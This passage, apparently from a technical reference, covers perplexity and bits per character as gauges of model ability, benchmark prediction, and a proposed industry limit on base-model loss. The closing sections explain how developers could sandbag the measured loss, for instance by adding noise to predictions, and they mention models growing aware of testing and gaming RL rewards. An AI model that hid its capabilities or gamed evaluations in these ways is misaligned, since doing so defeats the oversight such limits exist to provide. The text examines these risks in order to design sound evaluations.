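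A breakdown can also show that a model prefers the right sentence for an unexpected reason. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four models pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In the tests of pronouns like these, the words that differed accounted for at most half the difference in perplexity. They conclude that the models rely partly on other cues. However, some spread to other words is unavoidable, because changing one word changes the prediction of every word after it.

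### Sampling error and the choice of subset

Small subsets give noisy results. Suppose J needs an average of 1 bit more than K for the key fact in each of 100 articles, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 bits. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then runs from about 0 to 2 bits. Halving its width would take about 400 articles.

LongPPL has the same weakness. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), 50 government reports yielded 3,920 key tokens, about 80 per report, and one report had none. The tester should resample whole reports, as in other comparisons. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) left out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because they sometimes gave extremely high values.

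The result also depends on how the tester picks the subset. When Fang and colleagues dropped the rule that excludes hard tokens, LongPPL's correlation with the benchmarks almost disappeared. Changing the reference model, which chooses the key tokens, can reverse a ranking. Mistral 7B had a better LongPPL than Qwen2 7B with a Qwen model as the reference (2.68 against 2.99), but Qwen2 7B did better with a Mistral model (2.73 against 3.49).

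A developer who can choose which categories to report can easily find a flattering subset. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 unrelated categories of text. If each category has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" lead for the developer's model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

Choosing tokens by how predictable they turned out to be rewards overconfidence. Suppose that at 100 points in some long documents, the writer repeats a name from the first page 60 times and uses one particular alternative 40 times. LongPPL's rules would tend to select the 60 repetitions and leave out the 40 alternatives. A model that gives the repetition a probability of 60% and the alternative 40% needs 0.74 bits for each selected token. A model that gives them 99% and 1% needs only 0.01 bits, so it scores far better. Over all 100 points, though,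 the first model needs 97 bits and the second needs 267.

A tester can avoid this by selecting places in the text without looking at which word comes next, for example every point where the preceding text makes a name likely. To limit the other risks, the tester should choose the categories before scoring any model, publish every category's result alongside the total, and retest any surprising lead on new documents.

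## Predicting benchmark scores from bits per character

A model's average bits per character can predict its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), even though the average hides a lot of detail. If the prediction always held, a developer could estimate a model's abilities from a few million characters of new text instead of writing new exams. The best-known evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared 31 public models from 2023 and early 2024 on 12 benchmarks.

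### A nearly straight line

Huang and colleagues divided the benchmarks into three areas and paired each area with recent text of a similar kind. They tested the 19 general-purpose models in every area and the specialised models only in their own. The last column shows how far scores typically were from a straight line fitted to bits per character (BPC).

| Area | Test text | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation of BPC with average score | Typical error, in points |
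|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, 131 million characters | 5 | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | Python from GitHub, 98 million | 3 | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | arXiv maths papers, 101 million | 4 | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 |

A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a falling line. With all three areas averaged together, the correlation was −0.93.

On the knowledge benchmarks, the published scores rise by about 1.4 points for every 0.01 reduction in BPC. The fitted line is typically off by about 1.9 points for a single model, and therefore by about 2.7 points for the difference between two models. A gap of 0.02 BPC predicts a lead of 2.8 points, barely more than this error, so large gaps in BPC predict benchmark differences much more reliably than small ones. Among the six largest general-purpose models, which scored between 0.527 and 0.568 BPC,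 the correlation between BPC and benchmark score was only −0.31.

The design removed several sources of unfairness. Every model had the same 1,900-token window, which was long enough for the benchmark questions, so none could improve its BPC by using a longer context. Every model also ran on the same evaluation code. Because some developers train their models on the multiple-choice format, Huang and colleagues hid the list of options for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

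The strength of the relation depended on how well the text matched the benchmark. It was much weaker between BPC on web pages and maths scores, and between BPC on code and knowledge scores. Even a slight mismatch weakened the relation somewhat. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with BPC on web pages and −0.93 with BPC on textbooks. For maths problems that models solved by writing programs, BPC on a mixture of code and maths papers predicted scores better than BPC on either alone. A tester therefore has to know in advance which text draws on the ability being tested.

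Huang and colleagues tested only well-trained base models on short tasks. They left out weak models, whose scores are mostly noise, and post-trained models. The 31 models are also far from independent. The 19 general-purpose models came from seven developers, and seven of those models were versions of Meta's Llama. Within a family, larger models usually have both lower BPC and higher scores, so anything else that improves with size would correlate similarly with scores.

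### Line or curve?

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer coding models and found that the relationship between BPC and benchmark score was curved. The logarithm of the score fell linearly as BPC rose, so each equal increase in BPC divided the score by the same factor.

Such a curve can look straight if the models cover only a small part of it. Suppose the score halves with every 0.10 BPC, from 80% at 0.20 to 40% at 0.30 and 20% at 0.40. A straight line from the first point to the last gives 50% at 0.30, which is 10 percentage points too high. Between 0.20 and 0.24, the score falls from 80% to 60.6%, and a straight line between those two points is at most about 0.7 percentage points too high. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the range's width, so over a narrow range the ordinary scatter of a few percentage points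 hides it.

Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of their curve. The earlier coding results cover a wide range, with BPC from 0.225 to 0.393 and average scores from 8.5 to 52.0. They still don't show whether the suggestion is right, because the correlation with BPC is about −0.94 for both the scores and their logarithms.

The newer study also measured ability differently, testing code repair, explanation and reasoning as well as code generation. It calculated BPC on 17 million characters of code in nine languages, taken from repositories created between May and November 2024. At first, Xuyang and colleagues found no clear relation between the newer models' average scores and their BPC. They thought this was because some models failed to answer in the required format and others had trained on material that resembled the benchmarks.

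To fix this, they briefly trained every model on about 5,000 examples in the benchmarks' formats. This cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on one benchmark from 136 to 1. After this training, the correlation between BPC and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. BPC may therefore predict a base model's performance better after brief training on the format than before it.

The evidence for a curve over a line is weaker than that correlation suggests. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for the line, but the curve's error is in logarithms and the line's is in scores. A fair comparison would convert the curve's predictions back into scores. Neither shape can hold at every BPC. The curve in the example above would pass 100% at a BPC of about 0.17, and a falling straight line predicts scores below zero once BPC is high enough.

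### Equal loss with unequal ability

Even where the overall trend is strong, two models with nearly the same BPC can have very different scores. In Huang and colleagues' coding results, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B had a BPC of 0.316 and an average benchmark score of 32.0, while Falcon 40B had a BPC of 0.320 and an average score of 20.7. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek-Coder models had trained on private data similar to the benchmarks, but could not check.

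Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, avoided this uncertainty by generating text from an artificial grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained masked models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it.

Liu and colleagues trained two networks of the same design and size, one in the ordinary way and the other with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks without hurting its predictions. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. In a third case, they gave the classifier the true probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of a network's activations.

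| Input to the classifier | Loss, in nats | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The true probabilities gave the worst accuracy, although they have the best possible loss. A network can learn about a sentence's structure while predicting a word, and a classifier can use that information even though the final probabilities don't show it clearly.

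Liu and colleagues connect the difference to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the network's parameters change slightly. On a further task, the network with the harmful objective was less than half as flat by their measure and 5.5 points less accurate. These were small networks on artificial text, with losses close to the minimum, which models of real text may not reach. The result matters mainly when someone trains a model further or reads its activations, because two models that gave every text the same probability would get the same expected score on any benchmark that used only their outputs.

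Most developers train their models further, and lower loss doesn't guarantee a better result after that training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compared saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, the base model improved on every benchmark in the study. But after instruction training on the same dialogues, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token copy. It was no better than a copy that had stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens.

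To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to their parameters. Models with more pretraining had lower perplexity before the noise, but the same amount of noise raised it more. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, this larger increase outweighed the lower starting perplexity. They didn't see the problem in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may reach that point later or not at all.

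The two studies' results differ on the effect of long training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks became flatter and more useful when training continued after the loss levelled off. But both studies suggest that a model's response to further training depends on how sensitive its parameters are to change, which BPC doesn't measure.

### How training data changes the relation

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for what determines how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. They compared over 6,000 saved copies of models and fitted curves of the form

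L₂ ≈ K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

L₁ is the loss on general text and L₂ is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values of L₁ and L₂ that models trained on a given dataset can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser or architecture usually moved it a little, and changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings hardly moved it at all. The table compares four models, each with about 420 million parameters. Two use the standard transformer architecture found in Llama, and two use Mamba, a very different architecture. C4 contains only web pages, while the Pile is more varied. FineWeb-Edu, the general test text, is a collection of educational web pages.

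| Model | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| Llama | Pile | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Mamba | Pile | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

All four models predict the educational pages about equally well. But the Pile models do much better on the exam answers in MMLU, and the C4 models do better on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible ending for a description of everyday events. Knowing only that a model's loss was 3.3 wouldn't be enough to tell which of the two benchmarks it would do better on.

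This makes loss a better guide for comparing designs than for comparing datasets. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the idea that models with the same training data and the same perplexity have the same abilities. They assume this when they use tiny models to choose between designs, but they warn that tiny models are harder to tune. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 BPC of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A good design can therefore look bad in a small test because nobody found the right settings.

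Bits per character can also fail to predict benchmark scores when models are trained in different ways. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, byte-level models with a billion parameters reached lower bits per byte (BPB) than an ordinary token model but did worse on benchmarks. Some of the models were trained by distillation from another model. The models also used their computing budgets differently, with some using more computation on less data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

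Predicting single benchmarks is harder still. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend.

The choice of test text could reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama did better than C4 models with the same loss on web pages. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models with the same loss on program code instead, the C4 models did better. A narrow range of losses could also hide a trend. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed unrelated to loss in one group of models, but the trend was clearer in another group with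 a wider range of losses.

These results are consistent with the high correlations in Huang and colleagues' study, because averaging several benchmarks cancels some of the irregularities of each. But they limit how far the line can be extended, since a model with unusual training data, or a task unlike those in the average, may fall far from it. Training methods also change over time, and Ivanov reports that newer open-weight models do better than older ones at the same perplexity.

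### Scoring the correct answers

Developers can avoid having to find matching text by measuring bits per byte on the benchmark's own answers. The model reads the question, and the tester calculates how many bits it needs for the correct answer:

answer BPB = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) ÷ bytes in the answer

This can show progress long before a model gets anything right. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens of four bytes each, and the model has to write all of them exactly. If it gives each correct token the same probability, the results are:

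| Probability of each correct token | Chance of writing the whole answer | Answer BPB |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.129 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.080 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.038 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.018 |

The models in the first two rows would both score about zero on a test of 100 such questions. Their BPB differs by more than a third, so a developer could use it to tell them apart.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured the advantage on 30 benchmarks. Their "signal" is the largest difference between any two models' scores, and their "noise" is how much one model's score fluctuates across the last few copies saved during training. They divided both by the average score to compare measures with different units.

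They also tested whether small models could help a developer choose training data. Using models trained on 25 different datasets, they checked how often a pair of models with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as a pair with a billion parameters. Guessing would give the right order half the time.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, BPB | Same order, usual score | Same order, BPB |
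|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

The gains were largest for maths and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. Agreement improved little or not at all on ARC Easy and PIQA, even though their signal-to-noise ratios rose. BPB improved the agreement between small and large models on 90% of the 30 benchmarks.

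However, Heineman and colleagues define agreement using the same measure for both rankings. The 90% for competition maths means that BPB in small models predicted BPB in larger ones. It doesn't show that the better dataset produced a model that solved more problems.

They also used models with up to a billion parameters to predict the results of one with 13 billion. BPB gave smaller errors than the usual score on 73% of the benchmarks, but much larger errors on some. The error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

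*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used this approach to develop its open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The institute's small test models often scored no better than chance on ordinary benchmarks, but BPB on correct answers showed useful differences even at 190 million parameters. The developers also grouped similar tasks to reduce noise. One weakness is that another model wrote some of the reference answers for the coding tasks. A model trained on similar AI-written code might predict those answers well without being better at programming.

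### When the answer score misleads

Answer BPB depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score depends on how that probability compares with those of the other options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2% and a wrong one 0.4%. After more training, it has learned what such answers usually look like, and the probabilities rise to 2% and 4%. The correct answer now takes 5.6 bits instead of 9.0, but the wrong one is still twice as likely.

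Schaeffer and Koyejo show an extreme case with untrained models that differ only in their tokenisers. When these models chose an option letter on MMLU, they all scored 22.95% because they always picked the first option, but their answer BPB ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. With the full text of the answers instead of letters, BPB was best for vocabularies of 8,000 to 39,000 tokens, although accuracy was no better than chance at any vocabulary size. Researchers who use answer BPB to compare models with different tokenisers could therefore mistake an effect of the vocabulary for knowledge.

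The score also depends on the reference answer. A programming problem may have hundreds of correct solutions, and a capable model might assign a higher probability to one that looks nothing like the reference. A maths problem may take a page of working, which a model can't do if it has to predict the final number straight after the question. These limitations matter less when a developer compares small models that can't solve the tasks. Once models can solve some of the tasks, counting correct solutions is a more direct test.

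## Comparing developers' models and setting limits by loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures showing how well the company's base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Leading AI developers had rarely released such figures. Pachocki proposed that developers use measures like bits per character to agree on when to hold back. Anthropic published its own curve in response on 4 December. Both companies tested on their own private code, so outsiders have had to interpret the numbers without seeing the test text or the base models.

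### OpenAI's figures and proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a program to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large amount of text. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, a measure of compression can track general ability even when AI does much of the development work.

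The table gives the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Loss, in nats per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
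| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

At four characters per token, a loss of 0.76 nats per token would be 0.27 bits per character (BPC). The test text is held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. In an account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, Weights & Biases says OpenAI chose private code because of contamination in public tests.

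Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He expects the main current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested.

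A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects improvements in training methods. That matters if developers are getting more from the same hardware. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which he said was fewer than people tend to assume.

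Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also concedes that letting a model reason in writing before it answers can greatly improve the answer without lowering the model's loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers who set a limit at 0.70 would therefore be guessing at what it would prevent.

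### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted the losses of 13 models against release date and fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the later rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

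The ratio is uncertain because only the models released since February determine the steeper line. METR has since estimated the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Either a lasting increase in the pace of research or a one-off catch-up could produce this curve. gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues for a catch-up in *gw's Shortform* (2026). By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. A model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, then used two years of that research at once, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which would have been long enough for another large training run.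 gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing.

The two accounts predict different futures, so later results would help distinguish them, as would more data from the past. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used its backlog of improvements and spare computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of date. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, larger training runs would explain the fall. If they lay below it, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved, though the plot wouldn't show whether the improvements came in 2026 or had accumulated earlier.

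Anthropic's curve gives gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's update, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which would have left Anthropic with less catching up to do.

Recent models may also train on a larger share of code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's test without an equal improvement on other text. This is one version of the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that suggestion. OpenAI could check whether code explains the curve by scoring the same 13 models on recent prose. If the loss on prose bent downwards at the same time, a growing share of code could not be the main cause.

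Ivanov has done something similar with open-weight models and found that their scores on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated. That makes a large distortion less likely, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of those models did.

Broader measures of ability don't show the acceleration either. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR has a similar index. Techkoll reports that neither index shows a break in its trend in early 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration in its index, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning (RL), but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during that period.

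Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long output. Benchmarks let a model write many tokens before it answers, so better use of those tokens can raise its score without lowering its loss. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of long outputs and its recent progress mostly from better prediction, the index could rise steadily through both periods.

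### Did a new tokeniser shape the curve?

OpenAI used a tokeniser called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one called o200k for GPT-4o. The names refer to vocabularies of about 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Loss per token therefore isn't comparable between GPT-4o and the two earlier models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Mowshowitz reports the concern but doesn't resolve it. According to Davidmanheim, three OpenAI employees said that adjusting for tokenisers isn't hard, but they were answering a question about comparing different companies' models, so their reply doesn't show that the published curve includes an adjustment.

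OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of characters and tokens in its test code for each model. The table shows a possible result, using the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It assumes a test of one million characters and a new tokeniser that produces 4% fewer tokens.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, in nats | 0.910 | 0.904 |
| Tokens (assumed) | 250,000 | 240,000 |
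| Total, in bits | 328,000 | 313,000 |
| Bits per character | 0.328 | 0.313 |

On these assumptions, the loss per token falls by less than 1%, but GPT-4o needs 4.6% fewer bits for the same code, so the uncorrected curve would have hidden most of the progress between the two models. If the published losses already included a correction, or if both tokenisers produced the same number of tokens, bits per character would also fall by less than 1%.

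At a loss of 0.904, a 4% correction is 0.036, which is more than a year and a half of progress at METR's earlier rate. It would make the line before 2026 roughly 50% steeper and reduce the acceleration from about seven times to four or five. It would not remove the sharp fall in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. A tokeniser could have caused that fall only if OpenAI had changed tokenisers again and the new one produced more tokens.

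The problem is worse between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. If two models both need 0.30 bits per character, the one whose tokeniser splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.83 nats per token, while the one whose tokeniser splits them into 300 has a loss of 0.69. The second loss is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, although both models predict the text equally well. Different tokenisers can even reverse the order of two models, as the two-tokeniser example at the start of this reference shows.

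### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published losses for Anthropic's models, from Claude 1 through three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to limiting models by loss: it doesn't capture gains from RL, developers can manipulate it, and a limit could encourage a more dangerous kind of development.

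He also warns against comparing the heights of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be more predictable than the other. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that the units differ too, so only the curves' shapes can be compared.

Even the slopes of the two companies' loss curves need to be compared with care, because tokens may differ in average length. A fall of 0.10 nats per token is 0.036 bits per character if tokens average four characters, but 0.048 if they average three. Loss also has less room to fall on a codebase with more predictable text. The date when a curve bends is easier to compare than the steepness of the bend, provided neither company changed its tokeniser or the code it tests on at that point.

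Kaplan's main evidence that loss misses much of a model's ability comes from OpenAI's own models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Base-model loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

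GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both score higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss on Anthropic's code but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These results also hold on the public index, where Epoch AI gives GPT-4o about 129 and o3 about 147, a gap nearly as wide as on Anthropic's index. GPT-5.2 scores about 154, although Mowshowitz notes that its loss was little different from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

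Loss predicts scores better when the models' later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the strong correlation between BPC and benchmark scores among base models.

### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how quickly finished models would still improve if developers froze the loss of their base models. The estimate is based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov scored their base models on the same new text and adjusted the scores to remove the effect of different tokenisers.

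The next step was to fit a formula to the finished models' scores on Epoch's index:

ECI score = a − b × (base-model loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with the same base-model loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same era, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%).

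The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov calculated loss on code, web pages or miscellaneous text. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. The study left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine.

Ivanov concludes that, if the result carried over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The gain over two years would fall from 26.6 points to 13.8. o3 leads GPT-4o by about 18 points on the same index, so models under the limit could still improve by more than three quarters of that gap in that time.

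There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over, some of which Ivanov mentions. The open-weight developers were free to improve pretraining, but a limit would leave RL and longer reasoning as the main ways to improve a model. Developers would probably move staff and computing power into those methods, so the slowdown could be much less than half.

It could also be larger, despite Ivanov's "at most". The formula adds the effect of time to the effect of loss, as if the two were independent. If RL works better on a better base model, freezing the loss would also slow some of the gains from RL. The release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, so the 6.9 points don't measure RL alone.

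### What happens when the measure becomes a limit

In an ordinary comparison, a developer wants a low score, and testers look for mistakes that make the score too low, such as copies of the test text in the training data. But if there is a limit on how low the score can be, a developer close to it would want its base model to look worse than it is.

That is much harder to police. A valid low score proves that a model can predict the text well, because someone could use the model to compress the text to that size, but a high score doesn't prove that the model couldn't do better. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be arbitrarily capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

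A less obvious trick would be to mix a little noise into the predictions. Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.68, and its developer replaces each prediction with 92% of the original probabilities plus 8% spread evenly over the vocabulary. The loss rises by up to −ln 0.92 = 0.083, to about 0.76. The most likely token stays the same at every step, and the developer can remove the noise before RL begins. Kaplan points to more ordinary ways to change the loss, through the training setup or the test's format. For example, a model trained on code indented with tabs would do worse on a test indented with spaces, and it would be hard to prove that the developer intended this.

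If the limit applied to loss per token, a developer could also switch to a tokeniser with longer tokens. Measuring in bits per character would remove that option, though not the others.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting its useful abilities. Davidmanheim replies that base-model perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberately worsening it on a known dataset would be trivial. How much this matters depends on whether developers try to follow the spirit of an agreement or only its wording.

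A limit would also change what honest developers work on. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies to scale up RL, which may be more dangerous. During RL, a model may learn to get high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Two companies could report the same loss while one ran far riskier training than the other. The common limits Pachocki describes could account for this because they would also use other measurements, but developers would still have to agree on those.

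Research wouldn't stop at the limit either. Lorica notes that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman makes a similar point and prefers limits on computing power or delays before deployment. If a company spent a year improving its methods without training a better base model, it could make a large jump as soon as the limit rose or another country ignored it. According to gw, OpenAI's curve already shows such a jump, which came when the company applied two years of stored research at once.

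### What a comparable measurement would need

Developers would have to score their models on the same unseen text. An outside evaluator could commission new code and prose, or collect private documents with their owners' permission. The set should include several kinds of text, with a separate result for each, so that a company's emphasis on code doesn't decide the outcome. The code should come from many repositories.

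Every result should be in bits per character or bits per byte, calculated from the total loss on the original text. The evaluator should also fix the amount of earlier text each model sees, measured in characters. All models should be base models, scored at a temperature of 1.

Since the leading companies don't release their base models, the evaluator would probably have to work inside each company. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Kaplan, in reply, raised the idea of embedding evaluators in the companies. An evaluator with that access could confirm that the model being tested is the one that goes on to RL. The evaluator could also briefly train a copy on separate text in the same format as the test. If this sharply lowered the loss, the original score would have understated what the model could do, whether or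 not the developer intended it.

Once a company had seen the test text, the evaluator would need a new set. Scoring a fixed open-weight base model on both sets would help link the old results to the new ones. If the base model scored 0.40 bits per character on the old set and 0.44 on the new one, a similar rise in another model's score would probably reflect harder text rather than a worse model.

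OpenAI and Anthropic could try a rough version of this now without exchanging any code. Each could score the same open-weight base model on its private test set and publish the result beside its own models' scores, all in bits per character. The difference between a company's models and this shared model would still depend on how well the shared model fits that company's style of code, but it would be more comparable across the two companies than the losses they have published so far.

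An agreement would also have to allow for measurement error. Suppose the limit is 0.250 bits per character and a new model scores 0.252, with a 95% interval from 0.247 to 0.257. The evaluator can't tell whether the model has crossed the limit, so the companies should decide before any test whether a developer may continue in such a case.
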